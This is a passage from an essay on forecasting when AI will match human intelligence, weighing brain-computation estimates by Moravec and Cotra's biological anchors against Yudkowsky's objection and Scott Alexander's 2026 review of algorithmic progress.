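DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic test to select the better versions. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, with 48 multiplications. For such numbers, the earlier methods that also work on blocks of larger matrices needed at least 49. The new method cuts the multiplications for matrices with 1,024 rows from 282 million to 255 million. Mathematicians soon found a version that does not need complex numbers.

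Both systems refined a known kind of algorithm by searching for schemes of Strassen's type, and their savings were smaller than his reduction from 64 multiplications to 49.

A DeepMind project in reinforcement learning came closer to something new. A reinforcement-learning rule determines how an agent's experience changes its network, and people had always designed such rules by hand. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues trained a second network to produce the rule, and judged the rule by how well populations of agents learned with it. The resulting rule did better than the best hand-designed ones on 57 Atari games, and it also worked in games not used to develop it. Agents that use it learn to make predictions whose meaning no person chose. But like agents under older rules, they are layered networks that learn by backpropagation and use later predictions to correct earlier ones.

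Language models now search for ways to improve other language models. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, let an AI agent experiment for about two days with his program for training a small language model. In some 700 trials it found about twenty useful changes, most of them adjustments to existing settings. Together they cut the training time by 11 per cent.

The programs found methods that people had missed, which supports the part of the objection's fourth premise about finding algorithms. The results give little support to the third premise, because none of the methods uses a long chain of steps to do a task like seeing or planning with much less work. This is only weak evidence that no such method exists, since each search covered a limited range. AlphaTensor, for example, could only have found another scheme of multiplications.

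### Moravec's forecast

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated from his study of the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and machines to match human intelligence, around 2010. By then supercomputers had reached it, and the fastest had also passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, but no machine had human-level intelligence.

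This failure shows that a brain's worth of hardware is not enough without an algorithm to run on it. It is weak evidence about the fixed-workload assumption. A forecast like Moravec's is right only if the brain's amount of work is enough and people find a suitable algorithm in time. Without that algorithm, the forecast would have failed in the same way whether the least possible work is equal to the brain's or a thousandth of it.

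### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when a company could afford to train a system that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast corrected an omission by Moravec, who had considered only the computation needed to run a mind. Modern networks take far more computation to train than to run. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

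Cotra started with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶, assuming that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution. She then used the record of existing networks to estimate the computation needed to train one of that size. This estimate depends on the horizon, her term for how long a system must act before it learns how well it did. She also considered three other quantities from biology.

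| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| What all animals' nervous systems did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

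She assumed that better algorithms would halve these amounts every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that companies would spend more. From all this, she estimated a 10 per cent chance of such a system by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

The lowest anchor is the most direct use of the brain as a yardstick, and Cotra gave it the least weight. She multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because human technology usually takes more energy to make than its natural counterparts. She also argued that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would probably have succeeded already, since DeepMind had used 10²³ to train a program to play the video game *StarCraft*.

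Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, replied that no company can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. For the sake of argument, he assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from deep learning. Machines that ran it should then need less computation than the brain, in his view, because they could skip the neurons. He gives the example of a hypothetical circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round. Simulating all the neurons and their connections takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer could replace them with one line of code:

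y = sin(ωt + φ).

How much of the brain consists of circuits that are so easy to replace is another matter, and Byrnes does not claim to know.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected all such forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written mostly as an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that intelligent machines will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. Yudkowsky thinks brains and machines will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details of either.

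He argued that the computation needed to build a mind depends on how much people know about building minds. It falls as they learn more, and measuring the brain doesn't show how fast it falls or how much is needed at present. He was confident that it could fall below the brain's level, mainly because processors run faster than neurons. A processor that performs 1,000 operations in sequence can imitate 1,000 that run in parallel, but the reverse is not generally true. He wrote that if computers ran at a hundred steps a second, a spreadsheet program might need a billion processors, but this would not mean that spreadsheets inherently require that much computation.

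Yudkowsky thought this was too obvious to need a "very probably". The asymmetry is real, but a parallel method takes little extra work for some tasks, such as running totals. Nobody knows how much extra work it would take for thinking as a whole.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If better methods halve the computation needed only every two or three years, techniques from before 2017 should match GPT-2, released in 2019, with about twice the computation. He thought this absurd. Later measurements support his view, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that LSTMs needed about 77 times as much computation as transformers at 2017 scale. He expected the first generally intelligent machines to come from another such change of method, which a steady rate of improvement would not capture.

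### The replies

Open Philanthropy's side replied that the forecast was closer to a rough upper bound. By the time a company can afford to train a brain-sized network by a known method, someone will probably have succeeded by that method or a cheaper one. Such an estimate assumes only that the brain's amount of work is sufficient, so discovering a better algorithm would bring the date forward without showing that the bound was wrong.

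They also thought the comparison with energy was weak. Neural networks improve steadily with more computation, and began to recognise images and speech when computers came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain in computing power. There is no similar pattern for electrical power, except where it allows more computation. They also thought engineers were more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation than its efficiency in using power.

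Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about an upper bound. A bound holds only if the known method works at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Larger models have since improved well past that point, which supports Open Philanthropy's view on this point, though developers also changed how they train them.

Paul Christiano, the Open Philanthropy adviser who thought the brain nearly optimal for some tasks, also used chess as a test in the discussion that *Biological Anchors* reports. He compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern engine. With modern software, Fritz's makers could have matched its play using about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut their costs by far more than a factor of 1,000. The 50-fold fall in computation over roughly 20 years works out to about 1.2-fold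 a year, much slower than the estimates for language models.

Christiano noted that software matters much more if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because programmers can hardly scale the old programs up to that strength. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that more computation helps every algorithm up to a point, then helps very little. New algorithms raise that point, so their advantage looks modest at the old scale and enormous at the new one. Transformers and LSTMs later showed the same pattern. The pattern partly supports both sides. At a fixed level of play, the work fell by a moderate and measurable factor, as Cotra's model assumes, but at higher levels the choice of algorithm mattered more than any plausible amount of hardware.

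### Alexander's review in 2026

Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then, most forecasters expected human-level AI long before 2052. Alexander used a comparison by John Crox, who had checked Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model, against data from Epoch AI.

The comparison uses effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computation alone grew 3.6-fold (the same number by coincidence), and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 3. The forecasters had allowed a factor of only about 1.3 for algorithms, and this underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

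An error of that size matters because it compounds. The most advanced model of 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's middle anchors are ten billion times higher. Closing that gap takes 18 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and less than ten if it is 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than either rate implies, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in the new figures.

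Cotra wrote that algorithms were the part of her model she had studied least. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's figure, a halving every 16 months, but lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can't directly optimise for a general ability that no system yet has. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already made most of the possible gains on it, while many remained at the frontier.

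Alexander also looked for the change of method that Yudkowsky expected, and found none by 2026. Networks kept improving with scale much as before. The largest change came in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before they answer, but he did not think it big enough to count as a new paradigm.

The review therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that a forecast depends on how fast people learn to use computation better, and that measurements of the brain do not give this rate. It also supports Cotra's decision to treat the improvement as a steady multiplier on one kind of network, and finds that correcting the multiplier fixes most of her forecast. But if Gundlach and colleagues are also right, much of the multiplier came from the growth of computation itself and would shrink if that growth slowed.

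Alexander's review tests Cotra's growth rates much better than her anchors. He wrote it before any machine had reached the ability she was forecasting, so nobody could compare the computation it took with the brain's. He also found that dropping every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, a requirement a thousand times lower brings the date forward by only three years. So even a nearly correct date would be poor evidence that a machine needs to do as much computation as the brain.
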